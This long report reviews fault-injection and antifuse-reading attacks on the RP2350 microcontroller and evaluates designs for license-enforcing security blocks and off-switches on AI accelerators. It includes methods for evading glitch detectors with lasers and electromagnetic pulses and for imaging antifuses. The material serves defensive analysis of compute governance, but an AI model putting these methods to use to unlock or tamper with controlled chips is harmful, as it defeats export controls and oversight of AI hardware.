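Aedan Cullen, an independent researcher, defeated the eightfold storage and the check read at once. Both depended on the same block of antifuse memory, which had one power supply. When that supply failed, the memory could keep returning the last value it had read. If that was the known value, the check had already passed, and the chip accepted that value in place of its real settings.

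The bits in that value happened to allow debugging and to start the chip with a pair of processor cores that the signature check doesn't cover. Cullen could then easily read the secret.

The vote among eight copies made no difference, because the same wrong value replaced all of them, another shared-cause failure. The glitch detectors didn't help either, since they monitored a different power supply.

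Raspberry Pi doesn't consider the memory's behavior a flaw in itself, but says it interacted badly with the choice of known value. With a different value, the same disturbance might have left debugging off.

### Correct checks in the wrong place

Marius Muench, of the University of Birmingham, attacked the part of the boot ROM that accepts a restart command over USB. Raspberry Pi had protected this code against fault injection, and the code checked each command carefully before passing it to another function. That function carried out the restart without checking its input.

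Muench disturbed the chip's voltage to make it skip one instruction in that second function. The chip then restarted in a mode reserved for approved software that is already running, and ran Muench's program without checking its signature. The error occurred after the earlier checks, which had worked properly.

The glitch detectors should still have caught the disturbance. Muench and colleagues explain that the detectors were calibrated for the chip's normal speed, but the USB startup code runs more slowly. All four had the same calibration, so they became less sensitive together. Muench also had to overcome the coprocessor's random delays, and says the project took months and included many dead ends.

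Kévin Courdesses, another independent researcher, found a gap between when the chip loads a program and when it starts checking the signature. One error in that gap made the chip check a different program, which had a valid signature, and then run the unsigned program that Courdesses had loaded. Repeating the signature check wouldn't have helped if every repetition had checked the same wrong program.

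Courdesse caused the error with a laser to avoid triggering the glitch detectors. A laser can disturb a tiny part of a chip without disturbing the power supply, and the chip's four detectors cover very little of the silicon.

### Two errors instead of one

Hextree's attack is the only one of the five in which redundancy made the attacker cause more than one error. Before the chip accepts commands over USB, it locks the pages of antifuse memory that a user isn't allowed to read. The locking code calculates each lock value twice, compares the results, and reads the lock back afterward.

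Hextree disturbed two instructions with electromagnetic pulses, which left a page unlocked even though the checks passed. Like a laser, the pulses affected only part of the chip, so the glitch detectors could miss them. Raspberry Pi says this two-error attack worked fairly reliably.

Requiring a second error makes an attack slower, but perhaps not by enough. If each error succeeds independently once in 100 attempts, both succeed together once in 10,000. An automated setup that makes one attempt per second would then need less than three hours on average.

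Hextree also found that a side channel could reveal the coprocessor's random delays. Raspberry Pi now advises owners not to use the delays in their own software, because in practice they can make an attack easier to time.

In announcing the results, Raspberry Pi wrote that it had "revised downward our estimate of the effectiveness of our glitch detection scheme". It had also overestimated the difficulty of causing several errors reliably and the cost of laser attacks.

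### What four detectors add

The detectors still made voltage attacks much harder. IOActive ran a simple test program on the chip and disturbed the main processor's power supply at each of the detectors' four sensitivity levels. At the lowest level, almost 14% of attempts in the best run changed the result undetected. The second level was no better, and at the third the figure was still nearly 7%.

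At the highest level, the success rate fell to about one in 625,000 attempts. IOActive could make 30 attempts a second, so a success took just under six hours on average. These were ideal conditions, in which the vulnerable instruction ran constantly and the researchers controlled the whole chip. IOActive thought this method might take several months against a real product with additional software defenses.

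At the highest level, the disturbances that the detectors caught almost always triggered all four. This suggests the detectors mostly succeed or fail together when something disturbs the whole power supply, so four may add little over one. Several detectors should be more useful against a local disturbance, but Hextree and Courdesses both showed that one can miss all four.

These attacks succeeded even though the RP2350 was carefully designed. IOActive's evaluator, who had more than ten years' experience, thought it might be one of the most secure general-purpose microcontrollers on the market.

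### Reading antifuses with the chip switched off

IOActive's own winning entry avoided the votes, detectors and double checks by attacking the chip while it wasn't running. The only protection left was the antifuse memory itself, which had a very good reputation for security. Programming an antifuse breaks through a layer of insulation that can be as thin as a nanometer, and an ordinary electron microscope can't show the break. Skorobogatov had once written that identifying an antifuse's state was virtually impossible.

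An attacker could see each cell's state by cutting out the cell and examining it under a more powerful microscope. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, estimate that this takes about a day and several thousand dollars per bit. Reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars, even if the attacker already knew where to find it.

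Zonenberg and colleagues, all at IOActive, found a way to image many memory cells at once. They removed the layers above the memory and scanned it with a focused ion beam, which deposits electric charge. The charge drains away through a programmed cell and builds up on an unprogrammed one, so the two differ in brightness in the image. The contrast was strong enough for software to read the data.

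The researchers first spent about three days working out the memory's layout on two practice chips. The attack then took one day of preparation and a few hours with the instrument, and required only one copy of the target chip. They read 2,048 pairs of cells in about an hour, not counting most of the preparation.

A focused ion beam system costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or about $400 with an operator. Five hours with an operator would cost about $2,000. Even with a generous allowance for preparation, the total would be less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, however, describes the method as painstaking and expensive.

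Getting keys from many chips would be slow if each device had its own key, as Raspberry Pi recommends. At a little over a day per chip, one workbench would need more than 30 years for 10,000 chips, though an attacker could probably save time by preparing chips in batches.

### What the antifuse study leaves open

The method can't yet read every cell separately. Each electrical contact in this memory serves two cells, and the image shows only whether at least one of them is programmed. If the attacker knows that one cell in each pair is blank, they can read the other. Zonenberg and colleagues think this will often be true, because many products will store a single key on an otherwise empty page.

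They suggest storing each bit in one cell and its opposite in the other. Every pair then has exactly one programmed cell, so all the pairs look the same. This requires no change to the chip. But the researchers were already working on ways to tell the two cells apart, and expected someone to eventually defeat the remedy.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on one type of antifuse memory, designed by Synopsys and made on a 40-nanometer process. The same physics should apply to many other antifuse memories, including those with smaller features, but the researchers hadn't tested any. According to the datasheet, the attack also has a moderate chance of destroying a chip without recovering its contents.

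The attack destroys the chip even when it succeeds, so the key is useful only if it unlocks something elsewhere, such as a product's encrypted software. Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers to assume that an attacker can read any memory in a chip, and to use public-key methods or a different key for each device. Petrie's license check needs no stored secret, but any security block that kept one in antifuses would need to account for this attack.

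### What Raspberry Pi could repair

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reviewed the five attacks and estimated equipment costs for several of them. Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4, in July 2025.

| Found by | Errors the attacker had to cause | Equipment | Remedy for the original chip | Fixed in the A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | One | Voltage tools, well under $1,000 | None | Yes |
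| Muench | One | Inexpensive voltage tools | Disable one way of restarting | Yes |
| Courdesses | One | Home-built laser, under €1,000 | None | Yes |
| Hextree | Two | Electromagnetic pulse tools | Disable the USB startup mode | Yes |
| IOActive | None | Ion beam, $400 to $600 an hour with operator | Store each bit with its opposite | No |

Keysight warned that someone could build either voltage attack into a small add-on device, of a kind that typically costs less than $100. The buyer wouldn't need to repeat Muench's months of work.

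The repairs required new chips. Raspberry Pi changed some of the chip's wiring layers to correct the circuitry around the antifuse memory and to install a new boot ROM, which also included other defenses. The company stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock, but this did not fix chips already built into products.

The company then offered another $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on the code that decrypts the chip's software. This code splits sensitive values into several random parts and shuffles the order of its operations. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that nobody had won after almost six months. The company therefore removed the shuffling to make the task easier and extended the deadline to October 31, 2026. The lack of a winner is some evidence that the defense works, though one reader commented that the prize was too low to attract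 people with the necessary skills.

### An override outside the vote

In September 2026 Ledger Donjon, the security research team at the cryptocurrency wallet company Ledger, published an attack on the A4. The researchers set up their chip much as in the first challenge, with debugging permanently disabled and the glitch detectors at their highest sensitivity.

The setting that disables debugging is one of the settings with eight copies, but the RP2350 also has a register (a small, temporary store) that approved software can use to override it and turn debugging back on. The researchers located the register from the faint light that working circuits give off, then used laser pulses to change the two bits they needed.

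The researchers didn't have to corrupt any of the eight copies. The debugging setting was still "disabled", but the override had taken effect after the vote. With debugging restored, they reset the chip and read the secret from its antifuse memory before the chip's software could lock it.

Ledger Donjon used about $250,000 of laboratory equipment and had to open the chip's package, which is destructive and would be obvious to an inspector. Tyler August (2026) wrote in *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* that the effort needed to break into such a simple microcontroller was impressive, and that the glitch detection had ruled out the usual voltage methods.

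Ledger Donjon's equipment cost $250,000, hundreds of times as much as Cullen's, so the revision may have made the chip considerably harder to attack. But that figure, like the $170,000 once quoted for interposer attacks, is the cost of one setup. Courdesses had already shown that a home-built laser could do what Raspberry Pi expected to require much more expensive equipment. Nobody has shown whether similarly cheap equipment could carry out Ledger Donjon's attack.

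### A one-dollar chip and an AI accelerator

An RP2350 costs about a dollar, while a leading AI accelerator costs tens of thousands. Researchers could therefore ruin as many RP2350s as they liked while learning to attack them. Mistakes on an accelerator would be much more expensive, although a successful attack would also be worth far more. A faulty accelerator design would also be harder to replace, since a data center can hold many thousands of the chips.

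The condition of the chip after an attack matters more for an accelerator than it did in the challenge, where an entrant needed to recover one secret and could destroy the chip in the process. Someone who wants to use a locked accelerator needs it to keep working, probably for months and at close to full speed. IOActive's antifuse attack couldn't leave a chip in that condition, whatever secrets it revealed.

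Accelerators also have far more transistors than the RP2350 and are made on much finer processes than its 40 nanometers. But the RP2350 is a general-purpose chip, so it has to offer several ways to start, accept commands over USB and let developers debug their programs. Muench and colleagues list complicated startup paths among the dangers they learned about. A security block that only checks licenses could be much simpler.

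The RP2350's protections also all guard the same secret, so one successful attack was enough to expose it. An attacker who got past one of Petrie's security blocks would still face the others.

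## From firmware licenses to thousands of security blocks, 2024 to 2025

The idea of locking AI chips with licenses is older than the security block. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and asked for technical ways to support the restrictions. In January 2024, two reports (Aarne, Fist and Withers; Kulp and colleagues) proposed offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a current license from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) worked out a simple version that manufacturers might be able to deliver within a year. It required an update to the firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip, but no new hardware.

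### One license check per chip

A license in the 2024 scheme is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a license number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

When the chip starts, its security hardware checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. The firmware then looks for a license that names this chip, has a higher number than any license used before, and has a valid signature from the regulator. If it finds one, it records the number so that nobody can use the license again, and adds the allowed cycles to a meter that counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until the firmware finds another valid license.

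Petrie thought that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, probably had the necessary hardware already. Nvidia's product brief describes a security device that checks the firmware before the chip can start from it and rejects outdated versions. Without that protection, an owner could undo the licensing update by reinstalling older firmware. To reject old versions, the H100 must have some memory that an attacker can't easily rewrite, and the firmware could record used licenses there too. Petrie guessed that such a chip might have tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each license took one bit and covered eight days, 100 bits would last a little over two years, so the regulator might have to issue larger licenses less often.

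For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggested a different method, in which the chip sends the regulator a request containing random data each time it starts and waits for a signed reply. Petrie later built the security block around this exchange.

The firmware scheme depends on the chip running the right firmware. Petrie warned that anyone who could load different firmware could bypass the whole mechanism, and that owners could keep exploiting a flawed release for as long as their chips accepted it. Petrie also acknowledged that the scheme was open to physical attack, but thought such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Research on other processors supports only part of that. Buhren and Krachenfels had made AMD's security processor run their own software with about $42 of equipment, although they had to work on each chip separately.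 Their results don't show how well an H100 would resist physical attack.

Security experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) often said that it would help to have a hardware security module, a region of the chip that is simpler to protect because it is reserved for security. Nvidia's GPUs instead had a processor with broader duties. But one of the experts noted that the security community had broken the guarantees of every such module it had obtained. Strengthening security on the chip itself can also delay the whole product, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to avoid it. The paper therefore goes on to consider verification equipment outside the AI chip.

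*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers hardware outside the main chip, including the network cards that carry data between accelerators. A network card is typically simpler than a computer's main processor and can monitor much of what a large group of accelerators is doing, since their traffic passes through it. The small management processors already inside AI chips appear to have formally verified security logic, meaning someone has proved mathematically that it meets its specification. Such a proof protects well against design mistakes but less well against fault injection, which makes a correct design misbehave.

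In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025), Petrie still regarded firmware licensing as the fastest option but wrote that it could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on "single points of failure". The paper's new design gave each chip thousands of separate checks.

### From nonce to halt

Each security block goes through the same steps:

1. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero, so its part of the chip doesn't work.
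2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce. Other circuits on the chip collect the nonces from all the blocks, and the chip's owner sends them to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its own circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
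6. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip until another license arrives.

The circuits that collect the nonces, the owner's computer and the network don't have to be secure, because they can lose or delay a license but can't create one. Petrie suggests that a small general-purpose processor already on the chip could collect the nonces. In the firmware scheme, an attacker who controlled such a processor could also have controlled the license check.

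The nonce also prevents a problem that Petrie raised in 2024. Under the firmware scheme, owners could save up unused licenses and keep their chips running after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. A security block accepts a license only for the nonce it has sent out, so owners can't stockpile licenses.

This security creates a lot of work for the authorizer. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licenses per block per day. If every block needed its own signature, the authorizer would have to sign two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second.

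### Why the block is off by default

The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. A thief has to unplug an accelerator to steal it, so it will be locked when the thief plugs it in again, however much allowance it had left. The authorizer doesn't need to know where the chip is, or even that it is missing, as long as it refuses to license the new holder.

Honest owners' chips also stop if they lose contact with the authorizer for too long. Petrie recommends licenses that last long enough, perhaps days, for people to restore the connection. In an emergency, they could send nonces and licenses by satellite or carry them on storage devices. Longer licenses make accidental shutdowns less likely, but they also let an owner who has lost permission keep computing for longer.

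### Why the block sits inside essential logic

In Petrie's design, each block does a small job that the chip can't do without, and stops doing it when its allowance runs out. If the license check were separate from the computing circuits and just sent them a signal to start, an attacker would only have to imitate or replace that signal.

Petrie's simplest example is a switch that directs data around the chip. The switch sends a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Without a license, the switch stops routing data. Other blocks might do addition. An attacker would have to defeat a block's license check while keeping its switch or adder intact, because destroying the whole block would disable that circuit too.

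Modern chips run to tight schedules, and a signal that arrives even slightly late can cause an error. The designer can choose which jobs to give the blocks, and Petrie suggests placing the blocks where signals have time to spare, so that they don't slow the chip down.

The blocks also have to cover the whole chip, or an owner might rewrite a program to use only the unguarded circuits. Petrie calls this execution bypass and recommends auditing the chip's layout to make sure every route for computing or moving data passes through several blocks.

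Petrie is less clear about how many blocks an attacker would have to defeat. The figure is "every single security block" in the introduction but a majority later on. On a chip with 10,000 blocks, that would mean either 10,000 or 5,001. The right figure depends on whether a partly locked chip is still useful. Petrie argues that a fault in any part of the chip would make the whole computation faulty, which supports the higher figure. The lower one would make more sense if a chip could keep doing useful work with some of its parts locked.

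### How much of the chip the blocks would take up

Nearly all of a block's circuitry goes into checking signatures. Petrie estimates that this takes about 9,000 gates, the basic units of a digital circuit. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share taken up by 10,000 blocks would be

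10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The arithmetic is right, but 9,000 gates is probably too few. That number comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes a processor of 8,958 gates and gives its speed for point multiplication, the main calculation in an elliptic-curve signature. Checking a signature involves more than that. The same two engineers, Wenger and Hutter, built complete signature checkers for a companion study, *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (2011). These needed 15,747 or 16,618 gates, depending on the type of curve. At that size, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.8% of an H100.

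The processor with 8,958 gates also uses shorter keys than a modern system should. An elliptic curve's security in bits is about half the length of its key, according to NIST's *Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (2023), which sets out the curves recommended for US government use. The processor's 163-bit curve offers about 80 bits of security, so finding the private key would take roughly 2^80 steps. The weakest curves that NIST recommends offer 112 bits, which makes the search about four billion times longer. The complete signature checkers, with keys of 191 and 192 bits, also offer less than 112 bits of security.

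A block that met the recommendation would need a somewhat larger circuit. At 20,000 gates each, 10,000 blocks would take up 1% of an H100. Petrie's broader claim that the blocks would need very little space therefore holds up, though they would take up more than the 0.5%. Petrie doesn't estimate the size of blocks that use quantum-resistant signatures.

Speed shouldn't be a problem. Wenger and Hutter's slower design takes about 1.4 million clock cycles to check a signature. Even at only 10 million cycles a second, that is about a seventh of a second, and a block would need to do this only once or twice a day.

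Their designs also show more clearly what a compact signature checker contains. Each is a tiny 16-bit processor with its own memory and a fixed program of 1,500 to 1,900 entries, and the program takes up nearly half the area. A security block built this way would be far simpler than the startup system of a general-purpose chip, but still complicated enough to need careful checking.

### Could an old license work again?

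All the blocks of this type accept licenses signed with the same private key. If a block ever generated a nonce that some other block had used before, the old license would work again. Petrie calculates the chance of this from the number of licenses that the authorizer would issue over five years:

1,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 a day × 5 × 365 days = 3.65 trillion

Petrie gives the total as 36 trillion, which is ten times too high for these numbers but would be about right for chips with 10,000 blocks. The mistake makes no practical difference. There are 2^128 possible nonces, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so the chance that a new one matches any of the 3.65 trillion is about one in 10^26. Someone who drew a billion nonces a second for a year would have about one chance in three billion of a match.

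This assumes the nonces are random. Each block would generate its own from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose signal timing varies slightly and unpredictably. One published design needs only 70 transistors. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness to defend against attempts to bias the result.

Collecting the nonces would also mean sending data out of the chip, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes. Each nonce is 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks would produce 16 kilobytes and 10,000 blocks 160 kilobytes. These are small amounts, but Petrie expects they may worry companies that keep a data center disconnected from outside networks to protect its secrets. Encrypted data looks the same as random numbers, so a company couldn't tell by looking at the nonces whether they contained other data.

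### Blocks that work in other ways

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of blocks in each chip, so that a weakness in one kind doesn't unlock everything. The simplest change is to give some blocks a different signature algorithm or physical layout. Petrie also sketches three kinds of block that avoid one of the main design's assumptions.

Some blocks could do without random numbers, since it is hard to verify that a random number generator works. Such a block would make each nonce from its identification number and a count of the licenses it has used. It would store the count in antifuses, permanently changing one bit for each license. Daily licenses for five years would use 1,825 bits, so Petrie allows 2,000. Two licenses a day, as in the calculation for the main design, would use 3,650. The antifuses contain no secret, but writing to them requires a high voltage from outside the block,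 and Petrie acknowledges that an attacker may be able to disable that supply.

Other blocks could use symmetric cryptography, in case a quantum computer breaks the usual public-key methods. Each would store a 256-bit key in antifuses and use it to check licenses made with AES. The authorizer would have a copy of the key.

Petrie expects AES circuits to take up very little space, but gives an area that looks far too small. The paper cited for it, *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), describes a circuit at least 55% smaller than the best earlier design with the same kind of protection. A compact AES chip presented by Lan, of the Institute of Microelectronics in Singapore, is a better guide to the actual size. It occupies 1,800 square micrometers on a 40-nanometer process, about 90 times the area Petrie gives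 for the same process. Ten thousand circuits of that size would cover 18 square millimeters. They would shrink a great deal on the finer process of a modern accelerator, so the blocks should still fit easily, though protection against side channels would make them larger.

The last kind of block uses no cryptography. Before the chip leaves a trusted facility, the manufacturer fills each block's antifuses with 10,000 secret bits and gives the authorizer a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 of those bits, and a valid license must contain their values. It works like a bank asking for the third and eighth letters of a password.

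Each license reveals some of the secret to anyone who sees it. To slow this down, Petrie proposes issuing licenses monthly and allows for about 100 over five years. At 50 bits each, they would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An attacker would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request and have to guess the other 25, which have 2^25, or about 34 million, possible values. If the block takes one second per attempt, trying them all would take a little over a year.

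One year is the worst case. If each nonce selects its 50 bits at random, the selection will often include bits that earlier licenses have already revealed. After 100 licenses, an attacker would have seen about 39% of the secret instead of 50%, and would typically have to guess about 30 bits, which would take more than 30 years at the same speed. Even that is weak by cryptographic standards, so this kind of block is more useful as a backup than as the main protection.

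| Type of block | Kept in antifuses | Is it secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Nothing | No secret |
| No random numbers | Block number and license count | No |
| Symmetric key | 256-bit key | Yes |
| No cryptography | 10,000 bits shared with the authorizer | Yes |

The symmetric-key blocks and the blocks without cryptography therefore lack one of the main design's best features, which is that it stores no secret on the chip. IOActive has shown that an ion beam can read one type of antifuse memory, though this destroys the chip. The authorizer would also have to protect a copy of every secret. For a million chips with 1,000 symmetric-key blocks each, the keys alone would take up 32 gigabytes. Petrie mentions that physical unclonable functions, which derive a secret from tiny accidental differences between chips, could replace the antifuses in blocks without cryptography.

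### Who the blocks have to stop

The main opponent in Petrie's threat model is a well-funded non-government group, such as a secret project with a billion dollars and expert knowledge of hardware. It wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips without anyone noticing. Petrie doesn't count it as a failure if someone unlocks a few chips with great effort.

A more ambitious version of the threat model adds governments that attack the chips openly. These governments may have helped design or manufacture the chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. Petrie includes different kinds of blocks partly because of such opponents.

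Petrie also requires that nobody be able to use the security blocks to lock out a legitimate user, leak data or change the results of a computation. To catch hidden changes, inspectors would audit the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips and compare images of their circuits with that design.

Petrie's main defense against fault injection is the number of blocks. Causing an error in one circuit is usually unreliable, and the attacker would have to do it in thousands of physically separate circuits. Each block could also make its critical checks at a random time, so the attacker couldn't disturb them all at once. Glitch detectors in the blocks could reset the allowance when they detect a disturbance. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 also used random delays and glitch detectors, though on a much smaller scale and with mixed results.

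Petrie's defense against circuit editing relies partly on the small features of leading AI chips, which most common editing tools can't work on precisely. An attacker would have to make thousands of edits on every chip, and the designer could place the security transistors right next to the useful ones, so that each edit risks damaging the chip. A block could keep several copies of its allowance, so that changing one isn't enough. Designers could also put some blocks in hard-to-reach places, such as inside the memory stacks attached to an accelerator.

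Small features are a good defense only until tools improve, and Petrie claims only that they defeat most common tools. The need for thousands of edits per chip may be a more lasting obstacle, because someone who wants to use 10,000 chips would have to repeat the work on every one without ruining many of them.

Key extraction threatens only the blocks that store secrets. For those, Petrie recommends the usual protections against side channels and expects that having many blocks will help, because an attacker would need to extract more secrets.

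These defenses are sensible, but Petrie supports them with argument, not experiments. A manufacturer would also have to choose which to include, because randomized timing, glitch detectors and extra counters all make a block larger and more complicated than the 40,000-transistor version.

### How the block differs from a TPM or an enclave

| Device | What it stores | What it enforces | What must fail |
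|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Private keys and a record of startup | Conditions for using its secrets | The chip, its connection to the processor, or the startup record |
| Secure enclave | Private keys and the owner's or customer's data | Separation from the rest of the machine | The enclave, the encryption of its memory, or its attestation |
| Firmware license (2024) | Regulator's public key, chip number and used licenses | Permission to use the whole chip | The firmware check, the meter or the halt |
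| Security block (main design) | Authorizer's public key and a temporary allowance | Permission to use one piece of the chip | All or most of the blocks, or the authorizer's protection of its private key |

Petrie suggests that later versions could do more than turn chips on and off. Licenses might permit only certain AI models, or each block might log and attest to the computations it had allowed. The log would bring back some of the risks of a TPM, because a block would need its own secret to prove to a remote inspector that an entry is genuine, and an attacker who extracted that secret could forge entries.

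### A design on paper

No prototype of the many-block design was known as of December 2026. The closest published work is *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis. Forzani tested a single on-chip kill switch with a stored secret key, in circuit code for two GPU designs.

A prototype could settle some questions that calculations can't. The blocks may take up less than 1% of a chip's transistors, but Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of them among the other circuits could complicate the layout. A faulty block could also stop an authorized customer from using a chip. Petrie thinks manufacturers can manage this risk with the methods they already use for other components. But they would need to cooperate closely, and a new accelerator takes years to design and build.

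## Whether more blocks raise the cost of attack

Thousands of security blocks would fit on an AI chip, but adding blocks doesn't necessarily make the chip harder to unlock. It does if an attacker has to defeat every block. But if all the blocks hold the same secret, each added block gives the attacker another place to read it. And if a fault in any one block can stop the chip, each added block makes it more likely that the legitimate owner's chip will stop working.

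### One number of blocks, three results

As an illustration not based on any real chip, suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of defeating each block, independently of the others. The chance of defeating all n blocks is then 0.9^n. For 1,000 blocks that is about 10^-46, which is practically zero even though each block is very weak on its own.

Now add a 1% chance of a shared-cause failure, such as a design mistake that opens every block at once. The attacker's total chance is

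0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9^1000 ≈ 0.01

The first 44 blocks bring 0.9^n below 1%, and the other 956 add almost nothing. Halving the chance of a shared-cause failure would halve the attacker's chance of success, but doubling the number of blocks would not noticeably change it.

If every block stores the same secret, the attacker needs only one copy. With a 0.1% chance of reading each copy, the chance of getting the secret from 1,000 blocks is

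1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

More blocks also make it more likely that a fault will lock out someone who is entitled to use the chip. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that stops the chip, a chip with 10,000 blocks has about a 1% chance of such a lockout.

| Blocks | Attacker defeats all, no shared cause | Attacker defeats all, 1% shared cause | Attacker reads a shared secret | Owner locked out by a fault |
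|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 35% | 36% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | About 10^-46 | 1% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | About 10^-458 | 1% | Over 99.9% | 1% |

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real security block. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that rough probabilities are still useful because they can show that one design is better than another over a wide range of values. Here, adding blocks soon stops helping whether the chance of a shared-cause failure is 1% or 0.01%.

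### Every block, or just most of them

The table assumes that the attacker has to defeat every block. Petrie also mentions the possibility that a majority would be enough. In that case, an attacker with a 90% chance at each of 1,000 blocks would defeat about 900 on average and almost certainly succeed. With a 40% chance at each block, the attacker would have less than one chance in a billion of defeating the 501 needed.

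Under a majority rule, a large number of blocks protects the chip only if each block is more likely than not to withstand an attack. If the attacker has to defeat every block, enough weak blocks still make a strong defense.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt at the whole set. An attacker who could work through the blocks one at a time, keeping each success and retrying each failure, would need about 1,111 attempts to defeat 1,000 blocks if each attempt had a 90% chance of success. The attack would then take about 1,000 times as much work as defeating one block, which is a large increase but far less than 10^46 times.

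Putting security transistors right next to the useful ones, as Petrie recommends, would help because an attacker who ruins a chip while editing its circuits can't try again on that chip. If each edit had a 0.1% chance of ruining the chip, 37% of chips would still work after 1,000 edits, but only about one in 22,000 would after 10,000. If the risk were 0.01% per edit, 37% would survive 10,000 edits. Petrie doesn't estimate the real figure, so it is hard to say how much protection the risk of damage would provide.

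### Thirteen servers and one back door

Littlewood and Strigini use the Internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the right address for a website, to illustrate the problem. The designers meant the service to survive as long as one server was working. Disabling all 13 would take close to 13 times the effort of disabling one if the attacker had to attack the buildings that housed them or guess a separate, well-chosen password for each.

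But an attacker who found the same back door in all 13 servers could use it everywhere with very little extra effort. An attacker might also be able to subvert the whole set by corrupting one server, in which case each additional server would be another way in.

Petrie's main design is well protected against an attack that must be repeated from scratch on each block. It is more exposed to a design mistake, because its blocks are copies of one circuit and accept licenses signed with the same private key. Shared parts have caused joint failures before. The RP2350's eight copies of a setting shared one power supply, and ROCA affected many products because they used the same Infineon library.

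### Twenty-seven programs and the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to have different people design different blocks. Engineers had already tried this with software, calling it N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Reliability calculations for such systems usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

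In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests.

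The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a version they trusted. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

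About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but rounding made the answers wrong in borderline cases. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The faults that Knight and Leveson first analyzed all occurred in programs from both universities. Even the program by the programmer with the most real-time experience shared several faults with others.

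Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that it didn't show N-version programming was useless. Littlewood and Strigini say that systems with several versions were much more reliable on average than single versions, but much less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

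The experiment tested small programs on random inputs, so its figures don't transfer to security blocks, which are circuits that face attackers. But it does suggest that a chip with several separately designed blocks would be safer than one with thousands of copies of the same block, because a design mistake in one copy is in all of them. The chip with separate designs would still be less safe than a calculation that assumes the blocks fail independently would indicate.

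Separate designs used to be expensive because each one cost about as much as the first. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and that people have begun to experiment with this. Chip designers might use language models to produce separate designs for security blocks. However, designs from a single model could share conceptual mistakes, just as the students shared mistakes about geometry.

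### How much a second design helps

Littlewood and Strigini give an equation for the benefit of a second defense. They apply it to systems that detect intruders on a network, but it works equally well for two block designs, A and B. Let Q_A and Q_B be the chances that each design fails against an attack chosen at random. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if attacks that defeat A also tend to defeat B. Suppose each design fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, the covariance is zero and both designs fail against 1% of attacks. If the same attacks defeat both, the covariance is 0.09 and both fail against 10%, so the second design adds no protection. If no attack defeats both, the covariance is −0.01 and the joint failure rate is zero.

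Well-chosen designs can therefore do better than independent ones. In some software experiments, though, the covariance was much larger than the other term.

People attacking an off-switch can study the chip for months, pick the method that works on the most blocks, and then use it on 10,000 chips. So how well the blocks resist attacks on average matters less to a defender than whether any affordable attack defeats every design on the chip.

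### What different kinds of block still share

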